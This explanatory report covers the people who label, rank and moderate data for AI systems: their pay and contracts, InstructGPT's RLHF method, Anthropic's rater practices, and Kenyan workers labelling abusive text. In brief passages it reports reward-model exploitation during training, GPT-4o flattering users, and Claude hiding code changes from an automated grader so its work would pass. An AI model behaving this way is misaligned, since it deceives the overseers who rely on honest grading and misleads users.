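# The people who correct and supervise AI systems: their work, pay and conditions, and how their judgements change the models

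## Who corrects AI systems, and who employs them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems pay large numbers of people to prepare the material the systems learn from, judge their output, and step in when something goes wrong. Such a system is built around a model, a program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. Developers train the model by running many examples through it and adjusting it until its output comes close to what the examples call for. People have to make those examples, or at least check them. More than 50,000 people hand-labelled the 14 million images in ImageNet, the collection behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025, *Where does AI come from?*). The usual name for people paid to label, rank, write, review or correct material for an AI system is data workers.

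### Before release, in service and afterwards

Much of the work takes place before an AI system is released. Annotators label text, images, audio or video. For phone voice assistants, some people record spoken sentences, and others transcribe speech and note the speaker's tone, mood, gender and age. For *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) interviewed ten workers in China and Australia, most of whom did general tasks such as drawing boxes around objects in pictures for vending machines, drones and self-driving cars. Chatbots have added work that requires more judgement. Raters score or compare a model's answers, and other workers write sample answers for the model to imitate. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) describes annotators who correct competing answers and check them for accuracy, tone, ethics and possible harm.

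Other people work alongside a system that the public is already using. Content moderators decide whether posts or messages break a platform's rules, reviewers read chatbot conversations that a filter has flagged, and remote assistants answer queries sent by an automated system that is stuck, such as a driverless car at a blocked road. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found Brazilians checking social media posts about floods for Meta, the owner of Facebook, through a supplier called Appen. They received about $0.10 a post and had to check 40 an hour, or one every 90 seconds.

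Sometimes a human does the whole job that an AI system is supposed to do. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* describes staff in Madagascar who watch footage from supposedly smart cameras in Europe for the equivalent of 100 euros a month. Tubaro and colleagues call this "impersonation", a term from the earlier paper *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020).

After an AI system is released, people check it for errors. Raters judge whether the pages a search engine returned match what somebody typed. Auditors review samples of past decisions, and annotators relabel items that earlier colleagues got wrong. When a user appeals against a platform's removal of a holiday photo they say is harmless, a moderator reviews it, and if the user is right, the original label was wrong too. This work overlaps with the work done before release, because a mistake found in one version becomes a labelling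 job for the next. In *Development of AI*, Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024) therefore describe annotation, model development and verification as a loop.

### The chain from AI company to worker

AI companies seldom hire the people who correct their systems directly. The company sets the task, the quality standard and the deadline, then passes the job to an outsourcing firm (known as a BPO, for business process outsourcing) or to an online platform that hands out tasks to people at home. Either may subcontract further. Tubaro and colleagues see the same logic here as in other industries that have outsourced, in which the lead firm keeps the work it regards as its core and sheds responsibility for managing and paying everybody else, while still enforcing its standards on them. Workers outside the firm contribute to its profits but have little power to claim a share.

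A client's choice of intermediary depends partly on the task. Open marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, launched in 2005, suit large volumes of work and sudden peaks. They are poorly suited to confidential data, and a client can hardly supervise thousands of anonymous people. Outsourcing firms offer more control and continuity. The distinction has become less clear, because platforms such as Appen and Clickworker now also train and supervise groups of workers for particular projects.

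For most AI products, the public can't find out who the intermediary was. The fullest attempt to find out is a map by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 suppliers of data work. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. SOMO compiled the list only from public material: media reports, trade union statements and the companies' own publications. Silva says it is likely incomplete, and the business database Crunchbase lists almost 500 firms in data collection and labelling. Amazon's lead may also partly reflect which relationships happened to become public. Scale AI, one of the suppliers, did not confirm to SOMO that it works for Amazon. Twenty of the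 30 firms have their headquarters in the United States, but their workers may be elsewhere.

For a second map, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026), academics and a Swiss NGO worked with the African Content Moderators Union. Union members named companies they knew from experience, and the group then collected details from corporate websites. The workers' knowledge matters because firms in this trade change names and describe their business as "call centre services". The group found 17 firms with a reach across 43 of Africa's 55 countries. Six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe. The firms' clients are mostly North American and European.

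The map is a better guide to who is involved than to how much work they do. An office listed on a company's website doesn't establish that anyone labels data there, and the headcounts are unreliable. The paper lists more than three million employees for one firm, Africashore, a figure that cannot be right.

Clients have more bargaining power than any of these suppliers. Silva found that a single client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a supplier's revenue, while the big technology companies spread their orders over many suppliers and can move work between them. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, saying it wanted to improve efficiency, a year after US workers on the project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google had provided roughly 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, and Appen cut at least 100 direct employees. Nobody has published how many of Appen's contractors lost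 work.

### Three ways of hiring

*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report that the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, distinguishes six business models, mainly following *A Typology of AI Data Work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024). Under these models, a worker is an employee of the AI company, an employee of an outsourcing firm, or an independent contractor, whom the law treats as self-employed.

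Direct employees are the rarest. Some technology companies keep small internal teams for sensitive or secret material, and GIZ notes that these people work more closely with the engineers. An employee has a wage and whatever notice the local law requires, which in most of the United States is none. An employee's manager also works for the company that wrote the instructions, so complaints can reach that company directly. The teams stay small because labour at headquarters is expensive. Some of their members are long-term contractors, and GIZ found limited prospects and high pressure in these teams too. People who work on a company's own platform are not necessarily its employees. Microsoft runs an internal task platform, UHRS, but outside vendors recruit the people who work on it as independent contractors.

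An outsourcing firm's employee usually has a monthly wage, a supervisor and often a desk in an office, but contracts tend to be short. GIZ describes contracts in Kenya that employers deliberately set to expire before the worker would qualify for regular benefits. Alongside their map, Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 workers. Of the 63 who answered the question on contracts, 42 had contracts of a year or less, including 15 with contracts under three months, and another seven had no contract at all. Of the 58 who answered on pay, 42 earned $500 a month or less, while average earnings in Kenya are $590. The union circulated the questionnaire through its own network, nearly all respondents who gave a location were in Kenya, and 67 of the 81 were out of work at the time, so the results can't be generalised to all African data workers. The wage may also be less fixed than it looks, as GIZ cites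 cases where bonuses made up 50 to 70 per cent of total pay and a worker lost them by falling below a target.

Outsourced workers often have to complain to someone who can't fix the cause. The outsourcing firm signs the contract, but the client's prices and deadlines shape the working conditions. Silva notes that when workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied being their employer and pointed to the intermediary. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, argue that companies use this ambiguity about who the employer is. Fear also discourages complaints. Of the 63 people who answered Pidoux and colleagues' question on problems at work, 52 named reprisals for speaking up. Employees who share a workplace can still organise. In January 2026, workers at Covalen in Dublin, who do AI training and other services for Meta, went on strike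 for union recognition and better wages.

Independent contractors have the least protection. Platforms generally pay them by the task, and often only if the client accepts the result. They normally have no minimum wage, sick pay or notice period. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found that many remote workers in Europe and the US who train language models are not paid for their own training, meetings or breaks. AFP (2025) reported that most people in this line of work can lose it from one day to the next. One worker, Oskarina Fuentes, told the agency that an employer had failed to pay her around $900 for three months' work after an update to its payroll software. She could not name the company because she had signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids workers to speak about the job.

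Contractors' pay varies enormously. Yang's interviewees with doctorates or similar qualifications could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour if they lived in a rich country, though such work was rare. Those on general tasks made as little as A$6 a day. Location alone affects pay. Dias found a project that paid Americans $25, Brazilians $9 and Indians $7 for the same set of photos and videos of identity documents.

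Yang reports that platforms class workers as "users", and that workers have minimal rights to appeal against an assessment and may not know whether a person or an AI agent made it. Google used a platform that required workers to waive their right to collective legal action, according to Intercept Brasil, which Silva cites.

The companies say that contractors choose this. Scale AI told SOMO that its contractors decide when and how much they work, and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above local minimum wages. The claim about choice has some support. In Oxford Economics' survey of 914 US annotators on Scale AI's platform Outlier, 91 per cent named flexibility as a reason for doing the work, and 94 per cent had other professional or academic activities. But these are mostly graduates in a rich country with something else to live on, and their answers shouldn't be generalised to people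 in Venezuela or Kenya for whom the platform is the only income. There is a little outside evidence on minimum wages. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, has assessed four of the 30 suppliers on SOMO's list. All four scored below five out of ten, and only two guaranteed the minimum wage. Appen told SOMO that it has since introduced rates that meet it.

### How many people do this work

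Nobody has a sound worldwide count of these workers. Some writers have misread a World Bank figure of 150 to 430 million as one. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) gave it as the number of people who annotate data and write training texts for AI, and Du and Okolo repeated it in October 2025 as a count of "data laborers".

The number comes from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (Datta and Chen, 2023), which estimated how many people do online gig work of any kind, meaning paid tasks that a worker finds through an internet platform and delivers online. Its definition has eight categories, including software development, translation, design, bookkeeping and similar support, and management or legal consulting. One category covers small tasks such as tagging images and filling in surveys. Soon after the estimate appeared, *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (Casilli,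 2023) correctly described it as covering freelancing and micro-tasks together.

The exact range is 154 to 435 million, and the two figures come from different methods. For the lower figure, the World Bank's team added up the registered users on every platform it could find. About 60 per cent of platforms had published their number, and the team used a statistical model to predict the rest from website traffic. Since people sign up on 1.83 platforms on average, the team divided the total by 1.83 to get 154 million people, about 60 million of them active. The 154 million estimate is probably too low, mainly because Chinese websites are hard to measure.

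For the upper estimate, the team ran an online survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries and projected the shares of gig workers onto the world. Of the 7,015 complete responses, 956 came from online gig workers. The projection gave 132.5 million people with gig work as their main job, and 435 million including those who do it on the side or only occasionally. The team warns that the sampled countries have more gig workers than their neighbours, which raises the estimate.

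So the range includes many translators and programmers who have nothing to do with training AI. It also leaves out the staff of outsourcing firms, who do much of the moderation and labelling described above, because the report's definition of gig workers excludes employees. No simple correction would turn the range into a count of the people who train AI.

Some estimates cover a single country or platform. Oxford Economics estimates that about 200,000 people in the United States earned some money from data annotation in 2024, and it counts a further 9,000 full-time jobs. It did the study for Scale AI (Combs 2025), and scaled up that company's data using an estimate of the US market that ranged from $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion. The headcount is therefore rough, and it may count somebody who worked a single weekend the same as somebody who worked all year. GIZ reports that tens of thousands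 of people in the Philippines work as moderators for Western platforms. Amazon advertises more than 500,000 contractors through Mechanical Turk. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official statistics for Africa.

### How a judgement reaches the model

A worker's judgement can change a model in four ways, regardless of who employs the worker. First, labels train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories such as allowed and forbidden. Platforms, for instance, train automatic detection systems on content moderators' decisions. Second, rankings train a reward model, which learns from many human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then use its predictions to train a chatbot to give such answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Third, an expert's idea of a good answer can be written as a rubric, a list of criteria each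 worth points. Developers can use the resulting scores to test a model or train it. Fourth, a worker can rewrite a bad answer, and the model learns to imitate the new version.

Some judgements never reach a model. According to WageIndicator, the people in Madagascar who watch the camera footage don't annotate it, so on that evidence the system learns nothing from them and will continue to need them. Judgements that do reach a model may involve less human input than the client thinks. The Brazilians who had 90 seconds for each Meta post also had little guidance, and Dias found that they often asked ChatGPT how to classify the posts.

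## How raters' rankings shaped InstructGPT

In March 2022 OpenAI, which released ChatGPT later that year, described InstructGPT, a set of language models built from GPT-3. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in text from the internet. GPT-3 wrote fluently but often didn't do what it was asked. When the researchers asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more writing assignments. InstructGPT wrote the story, although more than 96 per cent of its training data was in English.

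InstructGPT's improvement came from examples that about 40 contractors wrote and ranked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the hiring criteria, the instructions, the size of each dataset and the formulas, so an outsider can trace how a rater's judgement affects the model.

### Hiring people who agreed with the researchers

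OpenAI found the contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and through Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, defined as text likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same prompt (the text a user types in). The researchers had labelled the same material and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt they could recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and hoped this question would help it choose a team that could recognise a broad range of sensitive speech. The cutoffs were about 75 per cent agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for writing, but they were flexible, and the final choice was subjective.

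The hiring test favoured people who already judged answers much as the researchers did. Once hired, the raters worked from the researchers' written instructions and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

The instructions asked for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, but these aims can conflict. When contractors produced training data, helpfulness to the user came first, whereas for the final evaluations OpenAI usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues explained that training a model to refuse requests involved difficult design decisions, which they left for later. The finished model mostly did what users asked, even where that could cause harm. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

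OpenAI told the contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the researchers suspect this taught InstructGPT its habit of hedging. When it was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the result.

Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent and Americans 17 per cent. About three quarters were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a degree. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, a much more positive result than in most of the surveys in the previous section. But the survey had no question about what they earned, and about half the team did not reply.

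Even this carefully chosen group often disagreed. Inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which two people give the same item the same label or ranking, was 72.6 per cent. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test, and its members agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. On this measure, screening for agreement with the researchers did not produce a more consistent team.

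Few developers publish how often their raters agree. A review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that most major papers on RLHF report no agreement statistics in their methods sections. Most of the disagreement is also missing from InstructGPT's training data, because most comparisons have a label from only one contractor, which cost less than collecting a second.

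### From rankings to a reward model

The contractors began by writing sample answers. The dataset for this step had 12,725 prompts, of which the contractors wrote 11,295 and customers supplied 1,430. OpenAI needed the contractors' prompts because people rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions at the time. The dataset had fewer separate instructions than prompts, because the researchers built several training examples from some instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers, continuing its training on this smaller set until it imitated them.

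Writing answers is slow, so contractors next ranked answers produced by OpenAI's models. For each prompt, a contractor saw between four and nine answers, scored each from 1 to 7, and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts or violent content. They then put the answers in order from best to worst, with ties allowed. This dataset covered 33,207 prompts, of which 26,584 came from customers.

One ranking yields many pairwise comparisons. If a contractor ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D, then A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D, which makes six pairs. Ranking K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36. These pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled pairs from different prompts together as if they were all independent, the model they were training overfitted, learning the peculiarities of the examples and doing worse on new ones. They solved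 this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

The model in question was the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being the one a rater prefers. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Because only the gap between scores matters, the researchers could shift the whole scale, and they set it so that the contractors' own written answers scored zero on average.

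At the start of training the scores predict the rankings badly. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is large when the reward model gives a low probability to the choice the rater made. For a prompt with N = K(K−1)/2 pairs it is:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum over all pairs of log P(higher-ranked answer preferred to lower-ranked answer)

The training procedure averages this over all prompts. Dividing by N stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

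To test whether the scores reflected more than the tastes of particular contractors, the researchers split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for raters whose choices they had been trained on. The contractors agreed with each other at close to the same rate, so there was little room to do better.

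### Training against the score

For the last step, OpenAI used 31,144 customer prompts and no new human labels. The fine-tuned model answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI repeated this 256,000 times. The roughly 40 raters didn't have to read any of these answers, because the reward model had been trained on their earlier rankings.

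A high score is only a prediction of what raters would like, and it becomes less reliable as answers differ more from the ones they ranked. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this problem at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a chatbot to score well on one model and tested it with the other. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the chatbot scored higher on the model it had trained against than on the other, a sign that it was exploiting that model's quirks.

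OpenAI's defence was a penalty for drifting away from the model that had learned from the written answers. The full training objective was:

objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(p(y|x) / q(y|x))] + γ E[log p(z)]

Here E means an average, x is a prompt and y is an answer. The model in training gives that answer with probability p(y|x), and the fine-tuned model it started from gives it with probability q(y|x). If the new model gives an answer much more often than the old one did, the logarithm grows and reduces the reward. The weight of this penalty, β, was 0.02. The last term, with a weight γ of 27.8, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text z from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI added this term because, without it, the model had lost some skill at tasks such as translation and reading comprehension.

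Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training on a small amount of human judgement had therefore improved answers for OpenAI's customers more than a hundredfold increase in size had. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases and GPT-3 in 41 per cent. The second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, liked the new models about as much. The last step of training took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3.

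### How a majority becomes a near-rule

The same formulas can magnify a modest preference. Suppose ten raters compare two answers to the same question, a blunt one (A) and a tactful one (B), and seven prefer A. The loss is smallest when the reward model predicts a 70 per cent chance for A, which requires a gap of ln(7/3), or 0.85. With no gap the average loss would be 0.69, at 0.85 it is 0.61, and at an overconfident gap of 2 it is back up to 0.73. So far the reward model has recorded the split among the raters faithfully. (In InstructGPT's case the ten votes would have to come from many similar prompts, because most comparisons had only one rater.)

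Now let the language model train against that score. Assume that it started out equally likely to give A or B, and leave aside the term for ordinary text. If p is the new chance of A, the quantity to maximise is:

p r(A) + (1−p) r(B) − β[p log(2p) + (1−p) log(2(1−p))]

Setting its slope to zero gives log(p/(1−p)) = (r(A) − r(B))/β. With β at 1, the odds of A are 7 to 3, and the model gives the blunt answer 70 per cent of the time, as the raters would. Halving β squares the odds to 49 to 9, which raises the blunt answer's share to about 84 per cent. With β at 0.1, its share is above 99.9 per cent.

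At InstructGPT's setting of 0.02, the optimum is odds of more than a quintillion to one in favour of the majority's answer. Real training stops long before that point, and a real prompt has far more than two possible answers. But training still pushes the model towards the majority's answer, and users may hardly ever see the one that three raters in ten preferred.

That is a fault if the three disagreed because the blunt answer insulted people like them, since training has then removed the only warning. If they misread the question, training has removed an error. Ouyang and colleagues recognised this, and suggested that when text affects a minority group, a developer might want to give more weight to raters from that group.

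### Anthropic leaves the definitions to the raters

Anthropic's researchers gave workers much less direction in their 2022 project. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, because they wanted to test the training method rather than prescribe definitions. Workers held an open-ended conversation with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The resulting datasets held about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 of them on helpfulness.

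Bai and colleagues also hired differently. They invited experienced US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and looked closely at those who produced the most, roughly 20 people who accounted for about 80 per cent of the data at that stage. They kept those who wrote sophisticated, varied conversations, guessing that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter anyone for agreement. They also hired people on Upwork, where it was easier to pay by the hour and so encourage careful work. When workers pointed out that one type of model replied slowly, which cut their hourly earnings, Anthropic raised the rate.

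The researchers and the workers agreed about 63 per cent of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. The figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 73 per cent, which measures agreement among contractors, but low agreement is unsurprising in a project that neither selected workers for agreement nor defined its terms. The team hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would compensate, and the workers did prefer the trained models to earlier ones.

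The freedom reduced accuracy. Anthropic told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and they often chose replies containing web links that didn't work. In one test, the researchers wrote two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted to not knowing, while the other was fluent and detailed but said there were 270 electors instead of 538. The reward model scored the second far higher. Raters' preference for replies that sound good can also teach a model to flatter, as happened with GPT-4o in 2025.

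### What a rater's judgement is for

OpenAI treated disagreement with its researchers as a reason not to hire a rater, while Anthropic tolerated it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that either approach can be right, depending on the rater's role, and that developers rarely state that role explicitly.

Sometimes raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. A company can reasonably decide for itself, for example, that its chatbot should sound neutral rather than excited. It should then hire raters who answer as the designers would, test them against the designers' labels and drop those who diverge too far. On such questions, disagreement among raters is noise, and the designers' answer is correct even if seven raters out of ten disagree with it.

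Raters can also supply evidence about something the designers don't know. If the question is whether a medicine dose is correct, the company needs people with medical knowledge. Agreement among them is a useful check, because a majority of independent, competent judges is more likely to be right than one judge. When the company wants to know what a community thinks, such as whether it is offensive to repeat a crude word from a popular song, the raters should resemble that community. A 70–30 split is then the finding, and the company should record the proportion instead of only the majority answer.

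Raters have the most power when they have the authority to decide, as a jury does. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The result is not in doubt, but he thinks the public should have a say in whether a chatbot refuses. A single contractor has no authority to make that decision, though a randomly chosen, representative group might if the company agreed to be bound by it. The company could not then remove members for dissenting. Such groups usually settle disputes by majority rule, but a minority that loses every time has grounds to object.

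Coyne classes InstructGPT as "extension", and OpenAI's researchers came close to saying the same when they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They also acknowledged that their contractors, and the customers whose prompts they used, did not represent everyone the models would affect. Most of those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Coyne classes Anthropic's project as "evidence" because it valued the workers' independent judgement.

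He also finds both projects inconsistent. OpenAI selected people for their agreement with its researchers, yet asked them which cultural groups they could speak about, which makes sense only if they know something the researchers don't. That criticism is fair, but his complaint about Anthropic is weaker. He takes its Slack channel with workers as a place to discuss hard cases, where the researchers could influence the workers' views, but Bai and colleagues describe it as a way to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems.

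A more serious risk is that a company could present its raters as independent experts or as the voice of the public while keeping control of the result. The raters may then seem partly to blame for a harmful answer. Coyne proposes splitting the work by type of question, with different raters and rules for style, facts, offensiveness and political controversy. That would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how much each part counts.

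Even if a company hired a representative group of raters, asked them about community standards and recorded the 70–30 split exactly, training with a low penalty would still push the model towards giving the majority's answer nearly every time. Respecting disagreement therefore requires changing the last step of training as well as the hiring.

### What has replaced human rankings

Since 2022, developers have found cheaper sources for much of this feedback. When an answer can be checked, as in mathematics or programming, a program can check it and assign the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) notes that such methods need a known correct answer, which most conversations lack. The methods can also go wrong when there is a correct answer. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its October report on its newest models that, during some training exercises, Claude had hidden code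 changes from the automated grader so that its work would pass.

For less clear-cut questions, a second model can do the ranking, a method called AI feedback. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared it with human ranking at equal cost. They priced a human comparison at $1.30 and an AI one at one to two cents, so $1,000 bought 769 human comparisons or, for helpfulness, about 98,000 AI ones. They trained three small open models on each kind of data. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, the AI data did as well as the human data or better. The gains from AI data levelled off after a few hundred dollars. Results from the best human data on helpfulness kept improving and, at $13,000, overtook those from AI data for two of the three models, but human data never caught up on summaries.

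This evidence is strong on price but weaker on quality, because another AI model judged the results and may share preferences with the AI that ranked the training data. The team checked the judge's choices against those of two team members on 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72 and 76 per cent of the time, and they agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. On summaries, the two people agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time, less often than the judge agreed with either of them. The price of AI feedback also excludes the cost of building the models that provide it.

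Written principles change what people contribute more than they reduce it. Anthropic trains its main models towards the values in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which people wrote, but models then produce much of the material that teaches those values. Anthropic found that training a model on AI-written documents about the constitution and AI-written stories about well-behaved AIs improved its conduct, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. In Coyne's terms, the people who write the principles extend their judgement, while the model that applies them draws on what "harmful" or "honest" means in the vast amount of human text it was trained on. He also points to a variant in which members of the public choose the principles, which would give them some of the authority that raters lack.

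Some recent systems combine these sources and keep people only for a final check. The method in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds up scores from rubrics, an overall rating and automatic code checks. Three ordinary users compared some of the results as a "sanity check", but three people are too few to support firm conclusions. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) went further and used cheaper models to grade answers during training and stronger ones to judge the outcome. Nobody had to label every response, but the study could not rule out that the two groups of models shared biases.

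Companies still use human rankings, however. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds that human feedback remains central even though training now includes much AI-made data. Neither paper gives the human share, and the companies publish too little for outsiders to calculate it.

The role of people at Anthropic is a little clearer. They write the principles, and the company's policy experts write the instructions for AI models that play difficult users in its election tests. Other Claude models grade many of the answers. Anthropic states in the system card published with Claude Opus 5 in 2026 that it still hires workers through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It promises to use only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working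 practices, but leaves the details of its standards for workers' wellbeing to its contracts with those platforms.

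## Labelling abusive text for OpenAI's filter, Kenya 2021–2022

Even after training on raters' rankings, InstructGPT would still write abuse if a user asked for it. To make a chatbot safe for the public, OpenAI therefore also built a filter, a separate classifier for hateful, violent and other abusive text. The filter learned from examples of such text that people had to read and label.

From November 2021, workers in Nairobi labelled abusive text for OpenAI's filter. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to their employer, Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with offices in East Africa. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, gives the fullest account. Perrigo interviewed four of the workers and saw payslips and hundreds of pages of the companies' internal documents.

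### The work and the counselling

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama set up a team for each subject. Perrigo counted around three dozen workers, while Rowe's *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* (2023) gives 51. Some passages came from the internet and others from AI systems, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023). The workers labelled each passage, down to subcategories such as incest. At first they didn't know the client was OpenAI.

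Sama and its staff disagree about the workload. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and that the passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Sama said it asked for 70. A labeller would have almost eight minutes per passage at 70 a shift, and about two minutes at 250. Mophat Okinyi told Rowe that he viewed up to 700 passages a day, but TheWrap describes him as a quality analyst, so he may have been checking other people's labels, which is probably quicker. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

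Staff could attend sessions with "wellness" counsellors. All four of Perrigo's interviewees said the sessions were unhelpful, and were rare because of pressure to produce more. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions. Sama replied that individual and group sessions with licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could have one-to-one counselling and refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited.

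In 2023 four former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate. They said in their petition, quoted in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, that they had received no psychosocial support. That goes further than what workers had told Perrigo. But Okinyi described to The Wall Street Journal a session in which the counsellor asks how your day was, which may not have seemed like support.

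### Why the contract ended early

Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months earlier than planned. It said it ended the work mainly because OpenAI had asked for illegal material. In February, Sama had begun a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and it supplied 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI mentioned illegal categories only after the pilot began, and that Sama then stopped the pilot and gave notice on its other work for OpenAI. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images in those categories and had not opened them.

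Four employees said their managers gave them a different reason, which was TIME's investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook, published on 14 February. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the firm would wind down the OpenAI work. Both explanations could be true. Sama gave Rowe a third, that it wanted to concentrate on labelling images for computer vision. This is less convincing, because Sama kept its moderation contract with Facebook for another year.

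Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs. When managers said they no longer wanted to expose staff to such content, the workers replied that the work was how they provided for their families.

### From a label to a blocked answer

OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the Kenyan workers had contributed to a detection tool it later built into ChatGPT, and to the removal of toxic material from training data. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company made a classifier of this kind. The paper thanks the data workers but names no supplier, so outsiders can't tell which labels came from Nairobi.

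OpenAI first defined five categories of text to detect: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some have grades of severity. A derogatory stereotype about a group counts as hate, and a call for violence against the group is a more serious form of it, but quoting either to comment on it is acceptable. Sex education is also acceptable, while erotic fiction counts as undesired even if nothing in it is illegal. Labellers therefore have to judge the purpose of a passage as well as its wording.

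The classifier is a small GPT model with a new final layer, which produces eight scores between 0 and 1 instead of predicting the next word. There is one score for each of the five categories and one each for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. Training pushes a score towards 1 on passages that labellers put in the category and towards 0 on the rest. The developer then chooses a cut-off, such as 0.5.

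Developers can use the scores to remove high-scoring passages from the training data, which leaves less abuse for the next model to learn from. They can also use the scores to screen a chatbot's conversations. The filter can then stop an abusive request or answer, but it does not change the model.

Abuse is rare in ordinary use, so the choice of which passages to label matters a great deal. Hateful threats made up only 0.017 per cent of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled. They used the latest version of the classifier to score a large random batch of customers' text, then picked some passages at random, some with high scores and some with scores closest to 0.5. A score near 0.5 means that the classifier's prediction is uncertain, so a human label there improves it the most. About 40 per cent of the passages picked by this mixed method, a form of active learning, were undesired,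 compared with 3.4 per cent when the team picked only at random.

This saves the developer money, because labellers find about twelve times as much abuse per hour. It also makes the work worse for the labellers, because two in five of the passages they read contain abuse, instead of one in thirty.

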